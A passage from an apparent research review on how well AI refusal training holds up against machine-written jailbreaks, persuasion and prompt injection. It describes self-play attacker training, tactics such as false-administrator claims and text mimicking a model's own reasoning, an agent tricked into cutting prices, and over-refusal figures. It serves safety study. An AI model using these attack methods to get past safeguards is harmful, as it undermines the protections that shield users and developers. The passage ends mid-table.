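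The study had no human persuaders, so a person might have done as well by simply repeating the request. It showed that refusals on some topics held against two capable machine persuaders, while those on others were weak enough to fail almost immediately.

### Newer training or larger models

The same study probably provides the best evidence for the optimistic view. Qwen3.5 comes in several sizes from one training pipeline, so Nogueira and colleagues could vary the target's size while keeping its training much the same. They compared the 397-billion-parameter version with the 4-billion-parameter version and with Qwen2.5 7B, an older small model from the same company. Each figure in the table is the average success rate over the six topics, based on 60 conversations.

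| Attacker | Target: Qwen3.5 397B | Target: Qwen3.5 4B | Target: Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 13% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 27% | 30% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 27% | 33% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 28% | 37% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 48% | 95% |

Making the target about a hundred times smaller raised the attackers' success rate by at most 9 points. The increase for any single attacker could be chance, although all five did slightly better against the smaller model. Replacing the small new model with the older Qwen2.5 7B raised the rate by roughly 45 to 65 points, and size cannot explain that increase because Qwen2.5 7B is the larger of the two.

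The weakest attacker did better against the older model than the strongest attacker did against either of the newer ones. In ten conversations with each target, Opus got seven essays denying the Holocaust from Qwen2.5 7B and none from Qwen3.5 4B. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that the attacker's ability matters less than the generation of the target's training.

This fits poorly with Panfilov and colleagues' finding that an attack's success depends on how much more capable the attacker is than the target. Qwen3.5 4B is presumably much less capable than the 397B version, but it resisted almost as well. Larger Qwen3.5 attackers also did hardly any better than smaller ones against the 397B target. The averages may hide some of the effect of capability, though, because the newer targets almost never gave way on the hardest topics, regardless of the attacker.

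The improvement may also have causes other than refusal training, since Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 differ in pretraining and design. Alibaba may have added machine-written attacks to the newer model's training. If so, the improvement would be evidence for training on such attacks, but not for transfer from human-written ones. The difference in size is also less dramatic than it looks, because the 397B model uses only about 17 billion parameters per token.

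Nogueira and colleagues also do not report how often Qwen2.5 7B would write these essays on a plain request. If it usually would, its poor result shows that its refusal training hardly covered these topics, as an optimist would say, but does not show how well refusals withstand persuasion.

### Refusals learned from fifteen examples

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, come closer to controlling which attacks a model learns from. Their method leaves the weights of a finished model unchanged and works on its attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier parts of the text. It selects 20% of the heads and multiplies the output of each by

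α = 5^tanh(s)

where s is a score that the method learns to compute from the head's current state. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the factor lies between 1/5 and 5. The method can therefore turn a head's contribution up or down, depending on the prompt, but it cannot reverse the contribution or replace it with something new.

Training took only 30 examples: 15 harmful prompts with refusals and 15 harmless prompts with ordinary answers. In one experiment the researchers trained a separate version on each of three kinds of harmful prompts: plain requests, human-written jailbreak prompts, and requests with odd strings attached, which a technique called GCG optimises against the model. They applied each version to five open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and tested every model on 2,115 new prompts covering nine types of attack. These were the three types from training, five other ways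 of optimising strings, and PAIR, in which an attacker model revises its prompts.

The table gives averages over the five models. Rejection is the share of attacks that the model refused, and the over-refusal figures come from 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts.

| Harmful prompts in training | Rejection, all nine types | Rejection, PAIR only | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.2% | 48.9% | 8.6% |
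| Plain requests | 96.44% | 93.8% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.32% | 98.5% | 11.1% |
| GCG strings | 97.18% | 92.3% | 11.4% |

After training on fifteen human-written attacks, the models rejected nearly all machine-written PAIR prompts, up from about half, and over-refusal rose slightly. Training on plain requests, with no disguise or argument, worked almost as well. Fifteen examples are too few to cover the range of possible attacks, so the models could probably already tell that many of the disguised requests were harmful, and the training made them act on this more consistently.

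PAIR is the only one of the nine attacks that a language model writes, though, and each of its attempts is a single prompt, so the experiment did not test persuasion over a conversation. The PAIR prompts behind the table also seem to come from attacks on the original models. When Obidov and colleagues let PAIR revise its prompts against the version trained on plain requests, the average rejection rate was 82%, compared with 94% in the table. Three times as many attacks got through once the attacker could adapt. They did not repeat this test on the version trained on human-written attacks, which is the one that matters most here.

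It is also unclear whether ordinary refusal training would transfer so well. Obidov and colleagues tried standard fine-tuning on 30 examples, with harmful prompts from all three sources. The models then rejected 96% of attacks, but they did so by refusing indiscriminately. They gave helpful answers to only 25% of harmless prompts, and four of the five fell to chance on a general knowledge test. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a much larger number of plain instructions, and these models did poorly against persuasion.

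The training method may therefore explain much of the good result. All five models had also already gone through their developers' own training, and any attacks in it could have contributed.

### Refusals in current models

The system cards that developers publish with new models suggest that strong refusals are possible in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two jailbreak tests that used machine attackers and left out the separate classifiers that protect the model in everyday use. One test has a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, half of them from an attacker that supplied none of Astra's training data. Astra refused at high rates. Its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, did worse, which OpenAI says was expected because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. In its account of Astra's development, OpenAI reports that Astra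 refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks and GPT‑5.6 Sol refused 59%.

The other test is more informative. Its attackers hold multi-turn conversations and adjust their strategy to the model's answers. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is demanding. If attempts were independent, a model that resisted 99% of them would pass only about 60% of the time at a budget of 50.

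Astra did better than earlier models, and OpenAI calls this promising evidence of generalisation because these attackers were quite different from the ones in Astra's training. Astra also declined fewer harmless requests, so blanket refusal does not seem to explain the improvement. This suggests that robustness can carry over to an unfamiliar machine attacker. But Astra had trained on machine-written attacks, so the result does not show that training on human-written ones would have been enough.

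OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more readily when its systems flag a user as potentially high-risk. This partly addresses the problem of the pharmacist, because the model then has information beyond the user's own story.

Later models can lose such gains. OpenAI said it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT‑6.2 models for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks had regressed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

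For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested an early version of GPT‑6.2 Astra, with the biological classifiers switched off, on requests for help with evading screening. The model rarely refused, unlike the earlier GPT‑6 Astra. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, and the whole assessment took less than three weeks. The requests apparently worked without skilled persuasion, and OpenAI fixed the problem quickly, which fits the idea that large failures come from gaps in training. The failure also means that developers have to check every new model again.

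Anthropic reports a smaller setback in Claude Mythos 5.1, which gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. The same system card covers Fable 5.1, so weaker refusals, and not only Franco's switch to a newer attacker, may explain why persuasive prompts succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5.

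Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well overall as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic noticed that it tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation. Intent-based training aims to produce this kind of behaviour, which should be especially useful against gradual persuasion, where no single message has to look harmful.

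## The case for training on machine-generated attacks

If attacker models are the threat, developers can run them before release and train on the attacks that succeed. Supporters of this approach can accept much of the evidence on both sides so far, because a developer who trains directly on machine-generated attacks depends less on whether refusals carry over from human-written ones.

Datasets of human-written attacks are small for refusal training. In 2022, Perez and colleagues' attacker model wrote more than ten times as many prompts as Anthropic collected from its crowdworkers. OpenAI's paper on its attacker model GPT‑Red argues that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited dataset and stay vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. The paper applies this criticism to attacks from human red teaming, from real misuse, and from models that are merely instructed to attack. On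 this view, a large set of machine-written prompts is not enough, and the attacker has to keep learning.

A fixed dataset also becomes less useful as training proceeds. Reinforcement learning works by comparing replies that earned different rewards. Once a model refuses every attack in the set, all its replies earn the same reward and it has little left to learn from them, even if it would still give way to an argument that nobody has written down. An attacker that trains alongside the model can keep finding attacks that work some of the time. People can also write new attacks as a model changes, as Meta's testers did for successive versions of Llama 2, but no human team can do so for every step of a training run. If Panfilov and colleagues are right that human testers will find fewer failures as models improve, the advantage of machines will grow.

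### From rounds of attack to self-play

Perez and colleagues used their attacker only to find failures. Ge and colleagues also used theirs to fix the target in MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming), published in 2023. In each round, an attacker model wrote prompts, and the researchers then fine-tuned the target on safe answers to them and the attacker on the prompts that had worked. Rainbow Teaming, published by Samvelyan and colleagues in 2024, was designed to find a variety of attacks. It used a language model to rework prompts and kept the best ones in a grid of harm types and attack styles, so that one successful trick could not displace the rest. However, the target stayed the same during the search, and a collection of one model's weaknesses goes out of date when that model is retrained.

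Self-play trains the attacker and the defender at the same time. In OpenAI's version, one pass through the loop goes as follows.

1. The training program picks a scenario, which consists of a conversation, some files and one defender from a pool.
2. It picks the place where the attacker may write, such as a single search result, and a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address.
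3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises. It then submits a final version, and the practice attempts do not count.
4. Ordinary code and judge models check that the attack keeps to the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The defender meets the final attack in the middle of its task and carries on from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing the original task.
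7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The revising in step 3 is worth doing. When OpenAI tested an untrained attacker, repeated revision succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts, and the difference grew with the number of attempts. The second half of step 6 also matters, because a defender rewarded only for resisting could learn to do nothing.

For harmful requests, the attacker tries to steer a conversation with a user, in one message or several, towards help that the model should withhold. For example, a harmless exchange about debugging might turn into a request for help with malware. A judge scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, which the attacker tries to raise and the defender tries to lower. To close two loopholes, OpenAI rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for something like a translation,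 since the reply would give the user nothing new. It also rejects attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation.

There is a theoretical argument for expecting this to produce a robust defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, treat the training as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

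min over attackers, max over defenders, of E[r(x, y)]

Here x is the attack, y is the defender's reply, and r is a reward model's score between −1 and 1. Harmful replies score below 0, and a bare refusal is assumed to score exactly 0. Suppose the players reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The defender's average score is then at least 0, because it could always refuse. It also cannot score below 0 on any single prompt, because the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt. The defender would then reply safely to every attack, including persuasion that nobody has thought of.

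This guarantee is much weaker in practice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach, and "safely" means only that the reward model rates the response as safe. A defender that refuses everything can also satisfy the theorem. But the proof does identify something a fixed dataset lacks, an opponent that can redirect its attacks to wherever the defender is weakest.

### GPT‑Red and GPT‑5.6

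OpenAI has tried self-play on by far the largest scale. It trained an attacker from GPT‑5.5, its best model at the time, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT‑5 models. The company called this the largest documented safety training run. Most scenarios were tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models in browsing, email, coding and other work, with a slot added for the attacker, so the supply of scenarios can grow along with the models' ordinary training.

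OpenAI also ran smaller experiments to see how much the attacker's learning contributes. It trained a small GPT‑5 model against three kinds of attacker: an untrained model that wrote attacks, an untrained model that could also revise them against the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. Since all three attackers were machines, this is evidence that training against an attacker that learns helps, but not that machine authorship itself does.

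During these runs, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a tactic and recovered when the attacker found another. Early in training, the attacker used crude orders to override previous instructions, and only later used more elaborate tricks, such as text that imitates the target's private reasoning. Training the attacker alone worked less well, because it mainly learned to beat the one defender it had practised on.

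Self-play against a single defender often had a similar problem, with the attacker settling on a narrow class of tactics. A defender trained on those attacks would learn little about others, and supporters of machine-generated training make the same criticism of human datasets. OpenAI addressed this by using many defenders with different strengths, so the attacker had to look for each one's weakness. When it trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, the attacks that worked on one did not always work on the other eight.

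OpenAI then used GPT‑Red to write attacks for training GPT‑5.6. It tried each attack repeatedly against a defender, trained GPT‑5.6 on the half that succeeded less often, and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each area of work, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands on its own. On these held-out sets, GPT‑5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

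Training on weak attacks and testing on strong ones is a sensible way to imitate attackers improving after a model's release. The weak and strong attacks came from the same attacker, though, so the split tests resistance to harder attacks better than resistance to unfamiliar ones. The lowest score means that nearly half of the attacks in that set still worked, although OpenAI notes that ambiguous cases and grading errors keep some scores below 100% for any model.

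The other results were stronger. OpenAI used GPT‑Red to attack GPT‑5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 public prompt injection competition, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded, even without the separate safeguards that normally protect the model in everyday use. GPT‑5.6 also resisted every attack people had written for the competition. The grader had counted one attack as successful, but a human check found this was a mistake. Against text that imitates the model's own reasoning, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT‑5.1 to 95.9% for GPT‑5.6.

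According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT‑Red, GPT‑5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections, which arrive in the conversation instead of in a web page or file. OpenAI also tested the model for general ability and over-refusal, and concluded that its robustness did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to GPT‑Red. GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.6 differ in many other ways, and OpenAI has trained on attacks from GPT‑Red's precursors since GPT‑5.2 according to the paper, or GPT‑5.3 according to the announcement. There was no otherwise identical version of GPT‑5.6 trained on an equal number of human-written attacks. Still, a rise from 5% to 96% on a tactic that an earlier version of GPT‑Red had discovered is hard to explain without training on machine-generated attacks.

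### Prompt injection is an easier case

All of these results concern prompt injection. GPT‑Red also practised on harmful requests and multi-turn conversations, but OpenAI says it had less training on these and on attacks that use images. Patiently persuading a model to give a harmful answer involves both a harmful request and a multi-turn conversation, so GPT‑Red provides its weakest evidence on the kind of attack in dispute.

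Success against injection might not carry over to refusals. A model can often resist an injected instruction by keeping track of where it came from, since text on a web page has no authority over the model, however persuasive it is. A user does have the authority to make requests, and the reasons given may be true, so the model has to judge the request itself. The training signal is also more reliable for injection. A few lines of code can check whether the defender revealed a secret PIN, but deciding how harmful an answer is requires a judge model, which makes mistakes.

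GPT‑6 Astra's jailbreak tests showed that refusals have improved in OpenAI's later models as well. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra is also significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol. The overview does not describe the new robustness training, so machine-written attacks may explain only part of the improvement.

Machine-generated attacks can also improve a product without changing the model's refusals. For GPT‑5.6, OpenAI used universal jailbreaks (methods that work on most requests in a domain) from automated red teaming to strengthen the separate systems that monitor for cyber abuse. OpenAI put more work into the model itself only for Astra.

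### Self-play on harmful requests

Academic groups have tested self-play directly on refusals, with much smaller models. In Self-RedTeam, a method from Liu and colleagues, a single model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites plain prompts, disguising harmful ones without changing their aim and making harmless ones look suspicious while keeping them harmless. As defender, it answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge model then decides whether the prompt and the answer were harmful and whether the defender refused.

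The attacker wins if it gets a harmful answer or tricks the defender into refusing a harmless prompt. Half of the 26,000 starting prompts were harmless, so refusing everything was a losing strategy. This seems to have prevented excessive refusals. A rival method, latent adversarial training, nearly eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but the share of harmless prompts it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4% in one test. After self-play, the share was about 95%. The Llama model did lose some general helpfulness, and its win rate on a standard comparison fell from 24.7% to 21.4%.

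Liu and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5 14B only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks, which is close to ordinary safety training. The table compares this version with one trained through self-play. Both trained versions also had some extra training in helpfulness. The first four results columns each cover one collection of disguised harmful prompts and give the share that got a harmful answer. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered.

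| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 96.9% |

Self-play training beat training on fixed attacks on three of the four collections and raised over-refusal by about two percentage points. On DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, it helped only in a version without the helpfulness training (4.0% against 12.2%). The defender trained on fixed attacks soon did almost perfectly in training but then did worse on new collections, which fits OpenAI's warning about overfitting.

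This is the most direct evidence that training against an attacker that adapts works better than training on a fixed dataset, but it doesn't compare machine-written attacks with human-written ones. The training prompts came from WildJailbreak, which an automated pipeline built using tactics found in real users' conversations, so the fixed dataset was already partly machine-generated. Self-play also produced about 50% more training samples, which may explain some of the gain.

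Self-play does not take long at this scale. With helpfulness training included, it took about three and a half hours on Llama 3.1 8B, the same as training on fixed attacks.

### Collapse and forgetting

Attackers in small-scale self-play also become repetitive, as OpenAI's did. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that did not learn, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using one tactic, but with self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *DACE* that attackers still become repetitive even when both sides learn, and that the defender forgets how to resist old tactics as the attacker moves on to new ones.

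To keep the attacker varied, they borrowed the ten attack styles of Rainbow Teaming and crossed them with 12 categories of harm, which gives a grid of 120 cells. The attacker has to declare a cell for each attack, and it earns a bonus for spreading its attacks across the grid:

bonus = (rise in entropy from this attack) / (largest rise that any one attack could bring)

Entropy measures how evenly the stored attacks are spread over the cells. An attack in the emptiest cell gets a bonus of about 1, and one in an overcrowded cell gets 0. Dividing by the largest possible rise in entropy keeps the bonus from shrinking as the archive fills up.

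To prevent forgetting, Yu and colleagues store successful attacks and mix some of them into the defender's later training. They estimate how dangerous each stored attack still is by

p = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

where s counts its successes and f its failures. A new attack has one success, so p = 2/3. If the defender resists it once, p falls to 1/2, and after a second failure it falls to 2/5, which is below the cut-off of 0.45, and the attack is dropped. Both counts also shrink by 10% each round, so old evidence gradually loses its weight. Attacks with few trials have uncertain estimates, and the method makes a point of trying some of these again.

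Both parts seem to be necessary. Without the bonus, the stored attacks covered 34.7% of the grid by the end of training, compared with all of it under the full method. Without the stored attacks, the final defender gave in to 24.5% of attacks from an early stage of training, compared with 7.3% under the full method. These figures come from one model and a single run of each version, but the differences are large.

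Yu and colleagues tested the resulting defender on 320 harmful requests, using attack methods not used in its training. PAIR, an attacker that revises its prompts, succeeded on 44.4% of the requests against the original Qwen2.5 7B, 31.9% after Self-RedTeam and 17.8% after DACE. For Llama 3.1 8B, DACE reduced PAIR's success from 37.2% to 7.2%. Yu and colleagues compared DACE with the original models, two other methods that train both the attacker and the defender, and two defences that work only when the model is in use, but not with a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks. The results therefore show progress within self-play but cannot add to Liu and colleagues' comparison.

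The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Yu and colleagues based their main results on Qwen3Guard, the judge model that had supplied the rewards in training. With that judge, WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts had a success rate of 6.8% against the DACE version of Qwen2.5 7B. With each of two judges that had played no part in the training, the rate was 25.7%. That is still far below the original model's 86.3% and 65.6% with the same two judges, and DACE kept its lead over the other methods. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero figures do not hold with an independent judge. Training on machine-generated attacks can evidently overfit as well, in this case to the judge that supplied the rewards.

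The results are least encouraging for attacks over several turns. X-Teaming uses one model to plan conversations and another to carry them out. Yu and colleagues counted an attack on a request as successful if any of ten planned strategies worked. By that measure, DACE lowered X-Teaming's success rate against Qwen2.5 7B only from 94.9% to 79.1% of 158 requests. The share of individual strategies that worked fell from 50.7% to 37.5%. In Liu and colleagues' own test, Self-RedTeam reduced X-Teaming's success rate against their 14-billion-parameter model from 76% to 66%.

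Both defenders had trained only on single prompts. So training on machine-written attacks does not automatically prepare a model for other machine-written attacks, and what the training attacks look like still matters. The obvious remedy is to include conversations in self-play, and OpenAI says it plans to do more of this.

Better attackers are also dangerous. Yu and colleagues used their trained attacker in AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated search method, and tested it on much larger models that it had never trained against. It succeeded on 15.0% of harmful requests against Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.9% against GPT‑5.5, about twice the rate of the same search with an untrained attacker. They have not released the attacker's weights, and OpenAI keeps GPT‑Red for internal use. Training attackers may therefore favour defenders mainly while only developers have access to the strongest ones.

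### Successful attacks that made training worse

Anthropic found that the choice of machine-generated attacks in the training data matters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built filters that block dangerous content in a language model's inputs and outputs. The filters are themselves language models, trained on machine-written examples based on a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For example, one constitution lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

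The team added attacks from an automated pipeline. A model without safety training received descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, outlined a long conversation in stages, and filled in each stage. Judge models picked out the attacks that had produced harmful output, and these served as examples for further attacks. People had therefore supplied the techniques that the pipeline varied, much as they did for Hagendorff and colleagues' persuaders.

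Training on every successful attack made the filters block too many harmless prompts. Many of the attacks had drawn harmful output from the target that didn't answer the intended question. These loosely relevant examples added noise, and the filters did worse on Anthropic's automated tests. Sharma and colleagues then compared each output with an unrestricted model's answer to the original question, and kept only the attacks whose outputs overlapped enough with that answer. They also added a nearly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

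Without the filters, a Claude model blocked 14% of attacks of kinds held out from training. With the finished filters, it blocked 95%. The filters refused only an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, but an extra 3.4% of legitimate questions about chemistry. An earlier version, which prioritized robustness above all, had refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

The pipeline's attacks and the harmless questions that balanced them generally made up less than 2% of the training samples, so the rise from 14% to 95% cannot be credited mainly to automated red teaming. But models also wrote or reworded most of the other examples, so the filters are still a success for machine-generated data more broadly.

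They are still separate filters, and the model behind them refuses no better than before. A filter only has to recognise dangerous content, while a model in refusal training must also stay helpful in every other respect. But the problem with loosely relevant attacks could easily arise in refusal training too, because a model trained on attacks that never reached their goal may learn to avoid the subject instead of the harm.

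## Are machine-written attacks different from human ones?

Training on machine-generated attacks is worthwhile only if they contain something that human-written attacks lack. A large and varied collection of human-written attacks might be enough if attacker models only recombine tactics that people already use. But if the models invent new tactics, no such collection can cover them, and protection depends on whether refusal training generalizes to tactics it didn't include.

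Whether machine-written attacks are new depends on how finely we categorize them. The appeal to authority is an old tactic, but almost every appeal is worded differently. A combination of familiar tactics can also be new. Even if machines use no new tactics, they might use the old ones in different proportions or with more skill. These two differences correspond to the two terms in the formula for the risk gap.

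### The tactics in machine persuasion

Hagendorff and colleagues counted the tactics that their reasoning models used as attackers. Two research assistants read a random sample of 20 conversations per attacker, labelling each new persuasive strategy until they found no more, and merged the labels into nine categories. The team then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check for missed strategies, which added a tenth category, and to label all the attackers' messages, with several labels allowed per message. Gemini labelled many messages as flattery or educational framing, and found heavy technical jargon in 44.42% of messages.

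Most of these tactics came from the attackers' instructions, which listed eight techniques. Only three of the ten categories (promises, threats and technical jargon) had no clear counterpart in that list, so the count is weak evidence of what an attacker would come up with on its own.

Jargon is an exception. Messages that used it averaged 532 tokens, and the longest was 8,001. Hagendorff and colleagues think the attackers had found a known weakness by chance, since other researchers had found that needlessly complex language can get past safety filters. A person could write this way too, but few people would type several hundred words of technical prose turn after turn, so human-written training data probably contains little of it. Jargon would then be a more common tactic in machine-written attacks, not a new one.

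The count could easily have missed new tactics of another kind. Gemini labelled each message in isolation, so it could not detect a strategy that unfolded over several turns, as Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge. It was also told to use the label "other" sparingly. One would expect multi-turn planning to be the biggest difference between a machine that can persist through a long conversation and a crowdworker with about four turns.

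The attacker models also differed. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped once they had a harmful answer, and R1 sometimes recognised that the answer was harmful and refused to go on. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. A dataset of attacks from one model could therefore be as lopsided as Anthropic's early dataset, in which about 50 people wrote most of the attacks.

Persuasion studies have so far found only tactics that human persuaders would recognise, though machines use them in unusual amounts. In the essay experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 went beyond its instructions, for example by claiming that other AI systems comply with such requests. But this is an appeal to social proof, a standard principle of influence among people.

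### People, GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑Red on the same task

Early automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work, according to OpenAI's GPT‑4-era post *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. GPT‑Red allows a better test because OpenAI compared it with people on the same task.

The task came from the 2025 prompt injection competition that OpenAI also used to test GPT‑5.6. OpenAI kept the competition's scenarios but replaced the human-written attacks with model-written ones, using GPT‑5.1 as the defender. GPT‑5.5 succeeded about as often as people had when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender, and much more often when it could test drafts on the defender and revise them. GPT‑Red, which was specially trained as an attacker, did best. OpenAI reports in its announcement that GPT‑Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%.

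The comparison between people and GPT‑5.5 with one attack comes closest to isolating authorship, and it shows hardly any difference in success. The attacks themselves may still have differed, since different attacks can succeed equally often. The machine's large lead came from access to the target and from training. GPT‑Red tended to make more attempts than GPT‑5.5, but that was not the only reason it won, because it also did better when both consulted the defender the same number of times. The gap between 84% and 13% therefore includes a great deal of practice that the human competitors did not have, which makes it a poor measure of how much better machines are at writing attacks.

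Training seems to help the attacker most on hard targets. OpenAI gave both models ten more scenarios where the attacker had to extract private data from a coding agent, and ran each attacker three times. GPT‑5.5 did about as well as GPT‑Red on the easier scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT‑Red kept finding attacks that worked.

The training may also have produced new tactics. The best candidate is text that imitates the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender mistakes a planted instruction for its own conclusion. OpenAI says the tactic was new when GPT‑Red found it, but outside researchers discovered it at about the same time, so it was probably within human reach. Still, no earlier dataset could have prepared a model for it. It is the clearest case of a new tactic defeating older training, since GPT‑5.1 resisted very few of these attacks despite substantial robustness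 training, none of which was against strong automated attackers.

However, the attack works by disguising where an instruction came from, not by persuading the model that the instruction is a good one. GPT‑Red used a more conversational attack to deceive a live AI agent that ran a vending machine business in OpenAI's office and talked to customers over Slack. It got the agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order an expensive item and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The attack included fabricated details suggesting that the message came from a trusted administrator. False authority is an old trick that Meta's annotators were already using in the attacks they wrote for Llama 2.

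Some machine-invented attacks are also artefacts of the test. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the defender was told never to output symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, because the automatic check would count the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. Such attacks are new in a sense, but training on them teaches a defender more about the grader than about real attackers.

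OpenAI adds that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT‑Red has not considered. If so, human-written and machine-written attacks each include tactics that the other lacks, and a developer who trained a model only on machine-written attacks would miss some human tactics.

### One tactic, two kinds of author

A more direct way to compare skill is to give people and machines the same tactic. Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych did this in *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) with POATE, an attack that hides a harmful request behind a harmless question with the opposite aim. People devised the tactic and wrote 32 worked examples, then GPT‑3.5 and a small model from Mistral applied it to new requests. The researchers compared the machine-written prompts with human-written ones of the same structure on five target models, using 50 harmful requests from each of three collections.

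The table shows which version had the higher average attack success rate across the five targets. The last column gives the share of requests for which GPT‑3.5's harmless question did not mirror the original aim.

| Collection | More successful author | Lead | Errors by GPT‑3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Machine | about 18% | 6% |
| XSTest | Human | about 12% | 22% |
| MaliciousInstructions | Human | about 6% | 2% |

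If these leads are percentage points, as they seem to be, they cancel out exactly. Machine-written attacks would have looked better in a test on AdvBench alone, and human-written attacks in a test on XSTest alone.

Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that people did better on XSTest because its requests are short and blunt, often just a violent verb with little context. GPT‑3.5 tended to turn these into vague questions about preventing harm, perhaps because its own safety training steered it away from violent words. This explanation is plausible for XSTest, but it doesn't explain the other two results. GPT‑3.5 made the fewest errors on MaliciousInstructions, and people still did better there, although their 6-point lead amounts to three requests out of 50 and may be due to chance.

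If the target refused, the automated version also sent a milder version of the prompt, and these retries produced about a fifth of its successes. It is unclear whether the human-written prompts were also retried this way. GPT‑3.5 is also a very weak attacker by current standards, so a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes on the blunt requests. Still, the experiment establishes that the effect of skill within a tactic can be positive or negative, depending on which harmful requests are used.

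### How much any two datasets differ

A safeguard might do worse on a machine-written dataset than on a human-written one for reasons unrelated to whether a human or a machine wrote it, and might do just as badly on a second human-written dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much performance drops when the dataset changes, using separate classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 public datasets and included malicious prompts (harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections) as well as ordinary prompts and emails.

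The usual test, cross-validation, shuffles all the prompts together, trains on most of them and tests on the rest, so prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test sets. Fomin also left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on that. The score was the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

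A classifier using activations from Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets, which means it ranked 8.8% of pairs wrongly instead of 0.4%. Across four models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Accuracy on individual datasets fell by 1 to 25 points. Results differed widely even between datasets of the same kind. For example, the classifier caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench when it had been trained on neither.

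One likely reason is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Several datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly by recognising the dataset instead of the attack. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap.

These are classifiers, not models that refuse, and Fomin notes that the test covers fixed datasets, not attackers who adapt. Fomin also did not sort the datasets by whether a human or a machine wrote them, so the study cannot show how much authorship adds to the differences between datasets. But its results suggest that a difference of 10 or 20 points between one human-written and one machine-written dataset is about what we might see between any two datasets.

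Some reported differences are larger than that. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that generates test questions on sensitive topics. It divides a topic into three levels of increasingly specific subtopics, searches for published research on them, notes which groups and countries the research concerns, and has a model write questions from those groups' point of view. The researchers tested three guard models, which are separate classifiers that label a prompt safe or unsafe, on these questions, on human-written questions, and on generic questions that a model wrote without the pipeline. The table shows the share of each set that each guard model labeled safe.

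| Topic | Guard model | Human-written | Generic machine-written | NodeSyn |
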